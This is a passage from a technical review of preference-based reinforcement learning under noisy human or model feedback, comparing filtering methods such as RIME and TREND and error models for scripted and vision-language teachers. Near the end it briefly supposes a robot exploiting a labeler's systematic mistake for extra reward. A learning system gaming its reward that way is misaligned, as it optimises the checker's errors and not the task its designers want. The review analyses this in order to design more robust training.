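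Lee and colleagues say they were following Christiano and colleagues here, but the 2017 method treats a wrong label differently. Suppose the network correctly gives segment A a 99% chance of being preferred, and the teacher picks B by accident. Under the ordinary loss, this label pulls A's total down with a slope of 0.99. Smoothing the label reduces the slope to 0.94. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers changes the predicted probability instead of the label, which reduces the slope to 0.15. B-Pref's result is therefore evidence about label smoothing, and does not show that building an error rate into the learner's model of the teacher would fail.

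The timing of queries also made no large difference in most tasks. Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of queries: PEBBLE's, which is uniform across sessions; Christiano and colleagues' decreasing schedule, which starts with twice as many queries per session as the uniform one; and an increasing schedule, which starts with half as many.

B-Pref makes this comparison only with the oracle, whose answers are equally reliable at every stage. Stoc's answers on Walker become more reliable as the robot improves, so waiting to ask that teacher might help. It might help to ask Equal early, before its tie threshold has grown.

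### Same names, different tests

B-Pref changes only one setting of the teacher at a time, so its results don't show how errors combine, though a real person could easily be forgetful, careless and undecided in the same session. Some later studies do combine the errors. Others use only some of the teachers. Cao and colleagues use only Stoc and Mistake, while *RIME* uses every teacher except Stoc.

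*RIME* also gives the robot more labels when more of them are wrong. Once the error rate reaches 20%, the budget doubles, from 500 to 1,000 queries on Walker, from 2,000 to 4,000 on Quadruped and from 10,000 to 20,000 on Button Press and Sweep Into. On Hammer, an arm task that is not in B-Pref, it rises from 20,000 to 80,000 at a 30% error rate, and a person would need 89 hours to label 80,000 queries. Because the budget grows with the error rate, a chart of performance against error rate understates the harm from wrong labels. The method's return on Walker falls from 909 at 10% errors to 741 at 30% with 1,000 queries, but to 493 with 500. *RIME* publishes both figures, so readers can separate the effect of more errors from the effect of more labels.

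Label budgets have also shrunk. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, report needing a tenth as many labels, with results at 50 labels on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Their reward network also learns from the robot's unlabelled experience how actions change the state. A person could give 50 labels in under four minutes, and even B-Pref's smallest budget is now generous for these tasks.

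Two studies from 2026 apply all five kinds of error, in different ways. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026), which trains robots for many simulated users with different tastes, applies all five to every query. The program first discounts the earlier steps, then tests for a skip and a tie, makes a noisy choice and flips 10% of the answers. The skip and tie tests therefore use discounted totals, unlike those in SimTeacher. Their thresholds depend on a fixed collection of behaviour, so they do not rise as the robot improves.

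Kim and Choi set β to 12. At this value, unless the program declares a tie, its noisy choice between two 25-step clips that differ by 0.06 in reward per step is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 82% for Stoc. The stochastic part of this teacher therefore adds hardly any randomness except on very close pairs.

With 12 users, the standard method's average satisfaction score fell in two of Kim and Choi's four settings when they added all five errors at once, and rose in the other two. This doesn't show that the combined errors are harmless, because Kim and Choi ruled out the worst effects of bad labels before they trained any policy. They trained every reward model until it agreed with the oracle on at least 90% of held-out comparisons. B-Pref's learner has no such safeguard, and a real user provides no oracle to check against.

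*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts the teachers to label single clips as good or bad, as a user would. For each label, the program picks one of the five error types at random. The skip error becomes random deletion, since there is no second clip to compare. At the two noise levels tested, the errors alter 16% and 28% of the labels.

In this version, the stochastic teacher gives each clip a score between 0 and 1 and calls it good with a probability that depends on β times the score's distance from 0.5. At β = 1, even a perfect clip gets the right label only 62% of the time. The teacher's labels are therefore close to random here, although the same β makes it almost flawless on many arm comparisons. At the lower noise level, the stochastic teacher accounts for nearly half or more of the altered labels, even though the program uses it for only one label in five.

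Other recent work adds teachers that B-Pref's settings do not include. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the errors depend on what the segments contain. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) replaces the single teacher with a group whose members each have a β of 1, 0 or −1. A member with a β of −1 tends to prefer the worse segment. On Walker, with groups of five, extra comparisons helped once reliable members were in the majority, but did not help in the same way when adversarial members dominated. An adversarial member was more useful than one who answered at random, presumably because a learner that identifies the adversary can reverse its answers but can recover nothing from random ones.

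### Conditions the score leaves out

Lee and colleagues say that B-Pref does not deeply explore images, sparse rewards, or how well a learned reward works under new conditions.

Two features of B-Pref limit what it can show about human teachers. A person would judge the robot from video, but B-Pref never tests whether a reward network can learn from the same images. Dense rewards also let the scripted teacher make very fine distinctions, such as ranking two failed attempts at Sweep Into by small differences in how much progress the arm made. A teacher scripted from a sparse reward, which is given only for success, could not tell the two attempts apart. A person would probably make finer distinctions than the sparse-reward teacher but coarser ones than the dense-reward teacher.

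The third omission is a direct test of the learned reward. B-Pref scores the policy trained on that reward, in the same simulator where the teacher gave the labels. Lee and colleagues plotted learned and true rewards over time and found them reasonably well aligned, but only with the oracle as teacher and only on behaviour from the policy trained on the learned reward. On a slippery floor or from an unusual starting position, the robot could reach states that no teacher compared, and a high benchmark score does not show that the learned reward would be accurate there.

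## Random label flips and methods for filtering them

The Mistake teacher, which reverses each label with a fixed probability ε, harmed learning most consistently of the imperfect teachers in B-Pref. This is a little surprising, because random flips favour no particular behaviour and should cancel out over enough labels. Robots rarely get that many labels, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the wrong ones without being told which they are.

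### What a constant flip rate does

Suppose a teacher would prefer segment A to segment B with probability p. After the flips, the label shows A if the teacher preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the teacher preferred B and a flip did occur. The two chances add up to

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). When ε is below 50%, flips therefore weaken the preference for the better segment but don't reverse it. At 50% the labels favour neither segment, and above 50% they favour the worse one.

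Flipping each label with probability ε shrinks the average lean toward one option by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and a weaker lean takes more labels to detect. The random scatter in an average of n labels falls as 1/√n, so n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound of the same form for language models trained directly on comparisons. With d parameters, n labels and a flip rate of ε, the error in what the model learns is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n). In Im and Li's (2025) analysis of language models, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, the tolerable flip rate approaches 50% as the labels accumulate, but much more slowly when good and bad examples look alike.

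*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend whether or not Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of its 300,000 labels, although the noisy results fitted the trend slightly less closely. Most robot experiments use far fewer labels, between 500 and 20,000. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) added label noise to Quadruped tasks, and every preference-based method it tested got worse as the noise neared 50%.

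Flips also distort the sizes of the learned rewards. Suppose a teacher with 10% flips compares three segments, ranked A, B and C. It picks the better segment 90% of the time in every pairing, and no Bradley-Terry model can match that pattern. With equally many labels on each pair, the best-fitting model predicts 84% for the neighbouring pairs and 96% for A over C. The learned rewards rank the segments correctly, but the flip rate and the robot's choice of pairs determine the gaps between them.

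The distortion is worse for a teacher like Stoc, whose error frequencies would otherwise show how far apart two segments are. With 10% flips added, a true gap of 10 produces the same label frequencies as a gap of 2.2 without flips. The size of the gap matters because the policy is trained to maximize total reward over an episode. For example, a correct ranking of segments is not enough to determine whether a fast gait is worth an occasional fall, because that depends on how bad a fall is.

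### Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

A learner that knows ε can compensate without identifying a single wrong label. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the ordinary loss L with

L̂ = ((1 − ε) · L(label) − ε · L(reversed label)) / (1 − 2ε).

If a network gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, the ordinary loss is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when it is B. With a flip rate of ε = 10%, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. If A really is better, nine labels in ten are A, and the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with a clean label.

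Label smoothing adds the same two losses together, which moves the network's prediction further from the oracle's. If the oracle's preference for A is 100% and flips reduce the share of labels favouring A to 90%, smoothing by 10% lowers the network's target again, to 82%. In the experiment in *RIME* with 30% flips, the smoothing was weaker and lowered the target only from 70% to 68%, so it is unsurprising that it had so little effect.

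The corrected loss has two drawbacks. It needs a value for ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues choose by cross-validation, testing candidate values on data held back from training. And because it subtracts a term, it has no lower bound, so a network flexible enough to memorise every label can push it towards minus infinity. Chowdhury and colleagues ran their experiments on text. For robots, most researchers have instead tried to find the wrong labels.

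### How RIME sorts the labels

The RIME method adds a filter to PEBBLE. The filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions. A randomly flipped label is an exception, so it should have an unusually high loss for a while.

*RIME* measures the mismatch between a label and the reward network's prediction by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a label that picks one segment, this is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives that label. Whenever the network trains, *RIME* treats each label in one of three ways.

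1. If −ln q is below a lower threshold, the program keeps the label.
2. If −ln q is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, the program reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. This happens when the network gives the label a probability below 0.1%.
3. If −ln q is between the two thresholds, the program leaves the label out of this update but tests it again at the next one.

The network reaches a probability of 0.1% when two 50-step segments differ by an average of only 0.14 in predicted reward per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

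The lower threshold is a lower bound on the loss of a wrong label. Suppose no correct label has a loss above ρ. The network then gives every correct label a probability of at least e^−ρ, so it gives any wrong label at most 1 − e^−ρ. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least −ln(1 − e^−ρ), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. With ρ = 0.5 the bound is 0.93, and any label with a lower loss must be correct.

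Of course, the program cannot look up the largest loss among the correct labels. It substitutes the largest divergence among the labels it used in the previous update. It also adds a margin:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + w · s

Here s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and w falls from 3 to 1 during training. The margin is there because an improving policy keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour. The network predicts badly on this behaviour, so even correct labels have high losses. A wide margin early in training keeps more of these correct labels.

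RIME performed much better with its moving threshold than with a fixed one. On Walker with 30% of labels flipped, its average return was 741, while the best of five fixed thresholds reached 468. On Button Press, the success rates were 80% and 65%. The moving threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. So by the end of training on Button Press, RIME kept a label only if the network already more or less predicted it.

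RIME's remaining component is a warm start. PEBBLE first explores without a teacher, then keeps the policy but resets the critic (the network that estimates long-run reward) and starts the reward network from random weights. RIME trains the reward network during exploration to predict the artificial reward for variety, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and keeps all three networks when training with the teacher begins.

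One purpose is to give the filter better predictions than random ones. Another is to avoid a sharp drop in performance when training on the teacher's labels begins. The critic estimates the sum of rewards over many future steps, so small errors in the learned reward can build up. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an average error of δ in the reward can grow to 100δ in the critic's estimates. It's less obvious that a reward for variety is a good basis for judging labels about walking, though it at least gives the network some knowledge of the states the robot has visited.

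### Results with 10% to 30% flips

*RIME* compares the method with PEBBLE and with SURF, RUNE and MRN, three later algorithms designed to learn from fewer labels. The table gives averages over five error rates from 10% to 30%, with ten runs at each. The first three rows show returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, and the last three show success rates.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
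| Walker | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

RIME is well ahead on five tasks and level with PEBBLE on Cheetah. The results behind these averages vary a lot, especially on Sweep Into and Hammer, where the standard deviation is about as large as the success rate. RIME also beat PEBBLE in a small trial with students as teachers.

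Removing wrong labels does not explain all of RIME's lead over PEBBLE. On Walker, RIME averaged 959 against PEBBLE's 877 even with an oracle teacher, which gives no wrong labels to remove.

The ablations, which removed one component at a time, show that the filter and the warm start help much more together than separately when labels are scarce. On Walker, with 1,000 labels and 30% of them flipped, PEBBLE alone averaged 431. Adding the warm start raised that to 483 and adding the filter raised it to 457, but adding both raised it to 741. On Button Press, with 20,000 labels, the filter alone raised the success rate from 22% to 65%, and adding the warm start brought it to 80%. Reversing the most suspicious labels, rather than just leaving them out, accounted for 29 of those 80 percentage points.

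Simpler defences recovered some of the loss. *RIME* tested four of them on top of PEBBLE, again with 30% flips.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| with absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| with truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| with adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
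| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Absolute error and truncated cross-entropy act as soft filters by limiting the influence of labels that the network considers very unlikely. When a label contradicts a correct 99% prediction, absolute error reduces the slope of the loss from 0.99 under ordinary cross-entropy to about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on how the loss is scaled.

Adaptive denoising drops the labels with the highest losses, up to a fixed share. On Quadruped and Button Press it comes close to RIME, so RIME's elaborate threshold may add little there. But the cap in these experiments was 30%, the true flip rate, which someone collecting labels from a real teacher would not know.

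### More labels, up to a point

Doubling the number of labels helped RIME far more than it helped PEBBLE. With 30% of labels flipped, RIME's return on Quadruped rose from 117 to 301, and its success rate on Button Press rose from 39% to 80%. PEBBLE's return rose from 125 to 165, and its success rate from 18% to 22%. RIME did better with half as many labels as PEBBLE in five of the six such comparisons that can be made from the results in *RIME* for Walker, Quadruped and Button Press.

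PEBBLE's small gains on Button Press and RIME's results at higher flip rates are both hard to reconcile with the idea that random flips average out. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 10,000 labels at a 40% flip rate are equivalent to about 400 perfect ones, and 1,000 labels at 30% are equivalent to 160. Yet RIME scored higher on Walker with the 1,000 labels, averaging 741 compared with 555 for the 10,000.

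The rule assumes that the learner averages its labels. A robot usually asks about each pair only once, so it can average only across similar pairs, and a flexible network can memorise a wrong label instead. Filters also have a problem at high flip rates, because they depend on a network trained on the same bad labels.

With 45% of labels flipped, RIME averaged 164 on Walker with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. It averaged 217 with 10,000 labels chosen at random, so the teacher's answers still seemed to help a little, but even 10,000 of them did not produce a good walker.

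### Why label-saving methods suffer most

MRN did better than PEBBLE on Walker, Quadruped and Hammer when an oracle provided the labels, but worse on all three when some labels were flipped. On Hammer, MRN's success rate fell from 67% to 6%, while PEBBLE's fell from 37% to 26%. The oracle figures are averages of five runs and vary widely. According to *RIME*, pursuing label efficiency makes these algorithms rely too heavily on the quality of each label.

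SURF's design may make it vulnerable to wrong labels. It reuses each label by cropping the compared segments to slightly different lengths, and it lets the reward network label further pairs itself when its confidence passes a threshold of at least 99%. A wrong label therefore enters the data in several versions and may also lead the network to produce new wrong labels. SURF averaged 211 on Walker, about what RIME got from labels assigned by coin flip.

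MRN trains the reward network partly according to how well the critic performs, so a wrong label can affect the result in a second way. RUNE rewards the robot for visiting states where several reward networks disagree. Contradictory labels may cause such disagreement on their own, and the robot would then spend its time exploring states where the teacher made mistakes. Nobody has isolated these mechanisms, and settings tuned for perfect labels may explain part of the damage.

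### TREND and its demonstrations

When a network selects its own training labels, it can become steadily more confident in an early mistake. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains three reward networks that select labels for one another. From each batch, the first network picks the 60% of labels with the smallest losses and passes them to the second. The second selects for the third, and the third for the first. The networks start from different weights and get the data in different orders, so that they make different mistakes.

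TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of each task. The policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase, and continues to imitate them while it trains on the learned reward.

On Button Press with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels among three networks raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. TREND, which combines label exchange with demonstrations, still did better when Huang and colleagues gave PEBBLE and RIME the same demonstrations. On Hammer, networks that selected labels for themselves did better than PEBBLE but worse than networks that exchanged them.

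Huang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the selected labels, which was about 80% on Hammer with 40% of labels flipped. Out of every 100 labels, then, the program discarded about 28 of the 40 wrong ones (70%) and 12 of the 60 correct ones (20%), which left 48 correct and 12 wrong.

The surviving errors are those that were plausible under a reward network's predictions, so collecting more labels may not average them out. The reduction from 40% to 20% may therefore help much less than it would if the remaining errors were random.

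The share of labels to keep also depends on an assumption about how often the teacher is wrong. Keeping 60% is ideal when 40% are wrong. Huang and colleagues found that results changed little between 50% and 65% but could deteriorate outside a suitable range. They also tried labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024. On a drawer-opening task, 36% of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. On Button Press and Hammer, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND performed poorly.

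### Methods that do not judge labels one at a time

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives a theoretical version of small-loss filtering. Its algorithm searches for the reward function and the subset of labels, a fraction 1 − ε of the data, that fit each other best. Because it chooses both together, it does not depend on an earlier network, but it again requires the value of ε.

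In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method fits corrections for individual labels along with the reward, and a penalty keeps most of the corrections at zero. They prove that it recovers the true reward if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. This guarantee does not cover the Mistake teacher, which flips labels at a constant rate, so its errors grow in proportion to the number of labels. The method improved robustness in their robot experiments.

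A method can also tolerate wrong labels without identifying them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, start with a large set of possible reward functions and use each batch of labels to rule some out. If a reward function had to agree with every label, a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the true reward function, so they allow a limited number of disagreements in each batch. With batches of ten and an allowance of three, a reward function stays in the set if it agrees with at least seven labels.

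The allowance has to cover the worst batch, because random flips produce more errors in some batches than in others. At a 20% flip rate, a batch of ten exceeds an allowance of three errors about 12% of the time. Over ten batches, the chance of ruling out the true reward function at least once is 72%. A larger allowance prevents this but rules out fewer wrong reward functions per batch. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies the same principle to robot policies that learn directly from comparisons, without a reward network, and reports strong performance with 30% of the labels corrupted.

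*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward networks at once and combines their outputs differently for different behaviour, to handle labels from annotators who contradict one another or themselves. This could help when the conflicts follow a pattern, but purely random flips have no pattern for an extra network to learn.

### A reward network that checks its own labels

Most of these filters are circular, because they flag a label as suspect when it contradicts a reward network trained on equally noisy labels.

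Suppose 30% of labels are wrong at random, the network predicts the right answer for 80% of new pairs, and the program keeps only labels that match the prediction. Out of 100 labels, it keeps 56 that are correct and 6 that are wrong, so the share of correct labels rises from 70% to 90%. But for the 20 pairs that the network gets wrong, the program discards all 14 of the teacher's correct labels and keeps the 6 wrong ones, which repeat the network's mistakes.

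So filtering makes the data cleaner overall but removes the labels that could have corrected the network. In this example, filtering helps only if the network is right more than half the time. At 40% accuracy, the share of correct labels would fall from 70% to 61%. This is why the network needs to be reasonably accurate before filtering starts, and probably why RIME fails at high flip rates.

Real filters are less strict than the one in the example. RIME uses a loose threshold early in training and retests the labels it set aside. A network can also improve on the pairs it gets wrong by learning from similar pairs that it gets right. Exchanging labels, as in TREND, helps to the extent that the three networks make different mistakes. Label errors that follow a pattern could cause all three to make the same mistakes, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement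 Learning* found that methods without a filter often beat RIME on such errors.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* shows an extreme effect of the circularity. Its method learns a reward and, at the same time, a trust value for each teacher. If a teacher's trust value turns negative, the method reverses that teacher's labels. With three reliable teachers and one who preferred the worse segment, it learned the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable teacher and three adversaries, it learned an inverted reward in all 200, trusting the adversaries and reversing the reliable teacher's labels. The paper calls this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

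The results also depended on the reward function's starting values. When these were large and random, the method got the direction right in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable teachers and one adversary. It assigned more trust to whichever teachers happened to agree with the starting values, and their labels then reinforced those values. The method mostly avoided this problem when the gaps between starting values were about the size an ordinary network produces.

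To avoid this circularity, a filter needs some evidence that does not come from the reward network. TREND uses demonstrations, and a small set of checked labels would also work. Repeating each question is another option, but it takes many repeats when the flip rate is high. If each answer has a 30% chance of being flipped, the majority of three answers is still wrong 22% of the time.

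## Errors that depend on what the teacher is shown

Random label flips partly cancel out over many similar pairs. But if a teacher is wrong about the same kind of pair every time, perhaps because the two clips look alike, more labels only reinforce the reward network's error. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), such errors are typical of the comparisons used to train language models, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement.

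### A flip rate for every pair

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das replace the fixed flip probability ε with a function N(A, B), the probability that the teacher gets this particular pair wrong. If T_o is the oracle's probability of preferring one segment to the other, the noisy teacher prefers A with probability

T(A ≻ B) = T_o(A ≻ B) · (1 − N(A, B)) + T_o(B ≻ A) · N(A, B).

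A constant N gives the Mistake teacher. Stoc also fits the formula, with an N that shrinks as the reward gap grows and never exceeds one half. If N exceeds one half for a pair, repeating the question tends to confirm the wrong answer. The average error rate does not show how many such pairs there are.

Li and colleagues try several versions of N. In similarity noise, the error probability is one over the squared distance between the clips, up to a maximum of 1. This is a slightly odd model of confusion, because a person who could not tell two clips apart would guess and be wrong half the time, whereas this teacher reliably picks the worse of two near-identical clips. Li and colleagues measure the distance either between the raw states and actions or between short codes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress a clip into a few hundred numbers.

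Magnitude noise affects pairs that differ greatly in some chosen feature, such as motor torque on the walking tasks, on the theory that violent movements make a robot look unstable. (The printed formula gives a different error rate when the two clips swap places, although N is supposed to be symmetric, so the description in words is probably the better guide.)

Margin noise depends on the learner's current reward network. The program ranks pairs by the gap between the two total rewards the network predicts, and flips the labels on the 10% to 40% with the smallest gaps. The affected pairs therefore change as the network learns. No human teacher could do this deliberately, because people cannot see the network's predictions. It is still a useful stress test, because many query selection rules favour these pairs.

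The hybrids rank pairs by α times the feature score plus (1 − α) times the margin score. Li and colleagues searched for the most damaging α, so the hybrid results are closer to a worst case than to a typical one. They also built an adversarial version that tries to get past RIME's filter by flipping the labels whose reversals the reward network rates as most probable.

### What structured errors did to RIME

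The main experiments use RIME, with five runs for each condition. RIME discards or reverses labels to which its reward network assigns low probability. The table shows the final return on Cheetah and the standard deviation across runs.

| Kind of error | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 652 ± 84 | 555 ± 79 | 473 ± 83 | 309 ± 102 |
| Similarity, raw distance | 585 ± 81 | 568 ± 64 | 381 ± 106 | 270 ± 161 |
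| Similarity, VAE | 601 ± 66 | 532 ± 176 | 369 ± 163 | 212 ± 107 |
| Magnitude | 642 ± 65 | 594 ± 72 | 440 ± 86 | 114 ± 68 |
| Margin | 550 ± 222 | 455 ± 136 | 182 ± 114 | 2 ± 5 |
| Distance hybrid | 562 ± 89 | 508 ± 124 | 295 ± 132 | 0.04 ± 0.08 |
| VAE hybrid | 569 ± 68 | 410 ± 227 | 433 ± 181 | 251 ± 150 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 522 ± 197 | 497 ± 86 | 403 ± 50 | 79 ± 73 |
| Adversarial | 565 ± 151 | 531 ± 72 | 408 ± 139 | 26 ± 36 |

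With 40% of labels wrong, the robot learned to run a little under uniform flips but learned nothing under margin noise or the distance hybrid. These differences are far larger than the spread between runs. At 10%, the robot also scored lower under every structured kind of error than under uniform flips, but only by 10 to 130 points, which is too little to reliably distinguish from chance with five runs.

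RIME's filter probably contributed to the collapse. When the network predicts nearly equal totals, it gives either answer a probability of about 50%, so a wrong label has a loss of about 0.69. That is below RIME's final thresholds for Walker and Button Press, so the filter would keep such a label. PEBBLE, which has no filter, averaged 188 under the same margin noise and 280 under the same distance hybrid.

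Across Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, structured errors gave a lower return than uniform flips in 65 of 96 comparisons, but on Walker alone they gave a higher return in 21 of 32. With 40% of Walker's labels wrong, RIME's return averaged 360 ± 166 under raw-distance similarity noise and 120 ± 104 under uniform flips. Even the adversarial noise gave a higher return on Walker than uniform flips at all four error rates.

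Magnitude noise was often the easiest type to handle on the arm tasks, where the chosen feature was the movement of the robot's hand. On Button Press at 40% noise, the return was 2,907 ± 704 under magnitude noise, 1,238 ± 934 under uniform flips and 68 ± 9 under margin noise. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect errors that all involve large values of one feature. Presumably the network learns enough about such plainly different clips from the clean labels to predict, with confidence, the opposite of the wrong labels.

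They also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which tries to remove wrong labels. By their count, RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME does better on the final returns in their appendix. There, at least one unfiltered method beat it in 26 of 32 cases on Cheetah, 16 on Walker and 9 on Quadruped, counting uniform flips as one of eight kinds of error. So when nobody knows what kind of errors the teacher makes, a filter designed for random flips may do worse than no filter, though on Quadruped it usually did better.

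### When mistakes on similar clips are cheap

Similarity noise had a mild effect on Walker because a wrong label on two nearly identical segments barely changes the reward network. The training loss pushes the worse segment's total predicted reward up and the better one's down, but the two segments give the network nearly the same inputs, so these changes almost cancel.

Suppose the reward has a single weight, R = w · x, where x is the distance the robot covers in the clip and w is currently 1. If two clips differ by 0.1 in x, the network gives the better one a probability of 52.5%, and a wrong label gives the loss a slope of 0.525 × 0.1, or about 0.05, with respect to w. If they differ by 3, the probability is 95% and the slope is about 2.9, so a wrong label on the obvious pair pushes w in the wrong direction more than 50 times as strongly.

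This argument assumes that similar clips have similar rewards, which is less safe when a task depends on small details. On Hammer, a robot-arm task, flipping 10% of the labels, chosen by raw-distance similarity, reduced RIME's return to 1,378 ± 1,176, compared with 4,058 ± 824 under uniform flips. A gripper holding the hammer's handle and one that has just missed it have almost the same joint positions, but only the first can use the hammer. Clips with similar VAE codes can also have quite different rewards.

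A designer who knows which kind of error to expect has a simple defence. On Walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues removed as many of the most similar pairs from training as there were errors, which consistently improved on plain RIME. Keeping only the least similar half of the pairs, without using the error rate, still helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong. They acknowledge that knowing the kind of error in advance is a strict assumption.

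### Vision-language models as noisy teachers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can act as a teacher whose errors are not programmed in. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave such models a one-sentence description of the goal and two still images from the robot's experience. The model first describes and compares the images, then answers 0, 1 or −1. An answer of −1 means there is no clear difference, and the program discards the pair. The researchers sorted the pairs into ten groups by how much the images differed in true progress on the task. The model was generally right more often, and declined to choose less often, when the difference in progress was larger.

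In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly. They took pairs of frames from a single demonstration, varied the gap between them, and averaged the results for five models.

| Frames apart | Declined to answer | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

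The last two rows cover fewer tasks because some demonstrations are too short. The prompt also encouraged the models to be cautious. In B-Pref's terms, this teacher combines Stoc with Equal. Wu and colleagues turned the measurements into a scripted teacher by fitting smooth curves for the chances of declining and of being right. Their script uses the difference in true reward as a stand-in for how different two images look, which they admit is a heuristic. It can fail when a ball is hidden, for example, because the two images may look almost the same despite a large difference in reward.

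Errors that concentrate on similar images could explain a result from Li and colleagues, who used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL as teachers for CartPole. In this task, the robot moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and a return closer to zero is better.

| Teacher | Labels wrong | Return | Return with the same share of uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
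| 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time, yet the robot learned far more from its labels than from labels flipped uniformly at the same rate. If 90% of the pairs look nearly identical, and a teacher guesses on those but labels the other 10% correctly, its error rate is 45%, but nearly all the informative labels are correct.

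The two larger models did worse than uniform flips, which this explanation does not predict. But Li and colleagues had enough compute for only one run with each, so these results are weak evidence for or against the explanation.

On Soccer, an arm task in which the robot pushes a ball into a goal, the three models mislabelled between 30% and 46% of pairs, and no policy solved the task. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal but partly hidden, and the model judged it to be out of view and preferred the other image. Such errors are more worrying because a teacher that made them regularly would penalise the robot for succeeding.

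*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers for language-model training, found that systematic errors behave much like noise when the model cannot exploit them for reward. By that test, a wrong guess about two equally tilted poles is harmless, but a robot could exploit the Soccer mistake for extra reward by leaving the ball visible in front of the goal.

The order of the images can also affect the teacher's choice. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed Ovis2, a 16-billion-parameter model, every ordered pair from 100 images on each of four arm tasks. It chose the second image in 81% to 94% of cases, and its accuracy was between 48% and 59%. Always choosing the second image would have been right 49.5% of the time. The noise function N cannot describe this bias because, under N, swapping the clips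 changes nothing.

If the program always showed a given pair in the same order, asking again would produce the same biased answer. When the order is random, the bias favours each image equally often, so it acts like a high rate of random label flips and pulls the learned rewards of the two images together. The program could also ask in both orders and discard the pair if the answers conflict. Wu and colleagues reduced the bias by having their models analyse each clip separately before comparing the two.

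Accuracy also varies a lot with the task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested models on 100 image pairs per task and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task. Several smaller models did well on some tasks but weren't reliable in general. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, reached 90% on two Minecraft tasks. These models are old or small, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a designer would still need to measure the error rate on the task at hand.

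Another option is to ask several language models, as *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does. Each model writes a program that scores whole trajectories, and a fusion rule combines the scores. The rule splits each model's belief between the two segments and "undecided". Suppose two models' scores both favour segment A by 60 to 40, and at most half of each model's belief can go to "undecided". Each model then assigns A a belief of 0.36, and the rule raises this to 0.50 because they agree. The increase makes sense if the models err independently, but if both make the same mistake, it increases the robot's confidence in the wrong answer.

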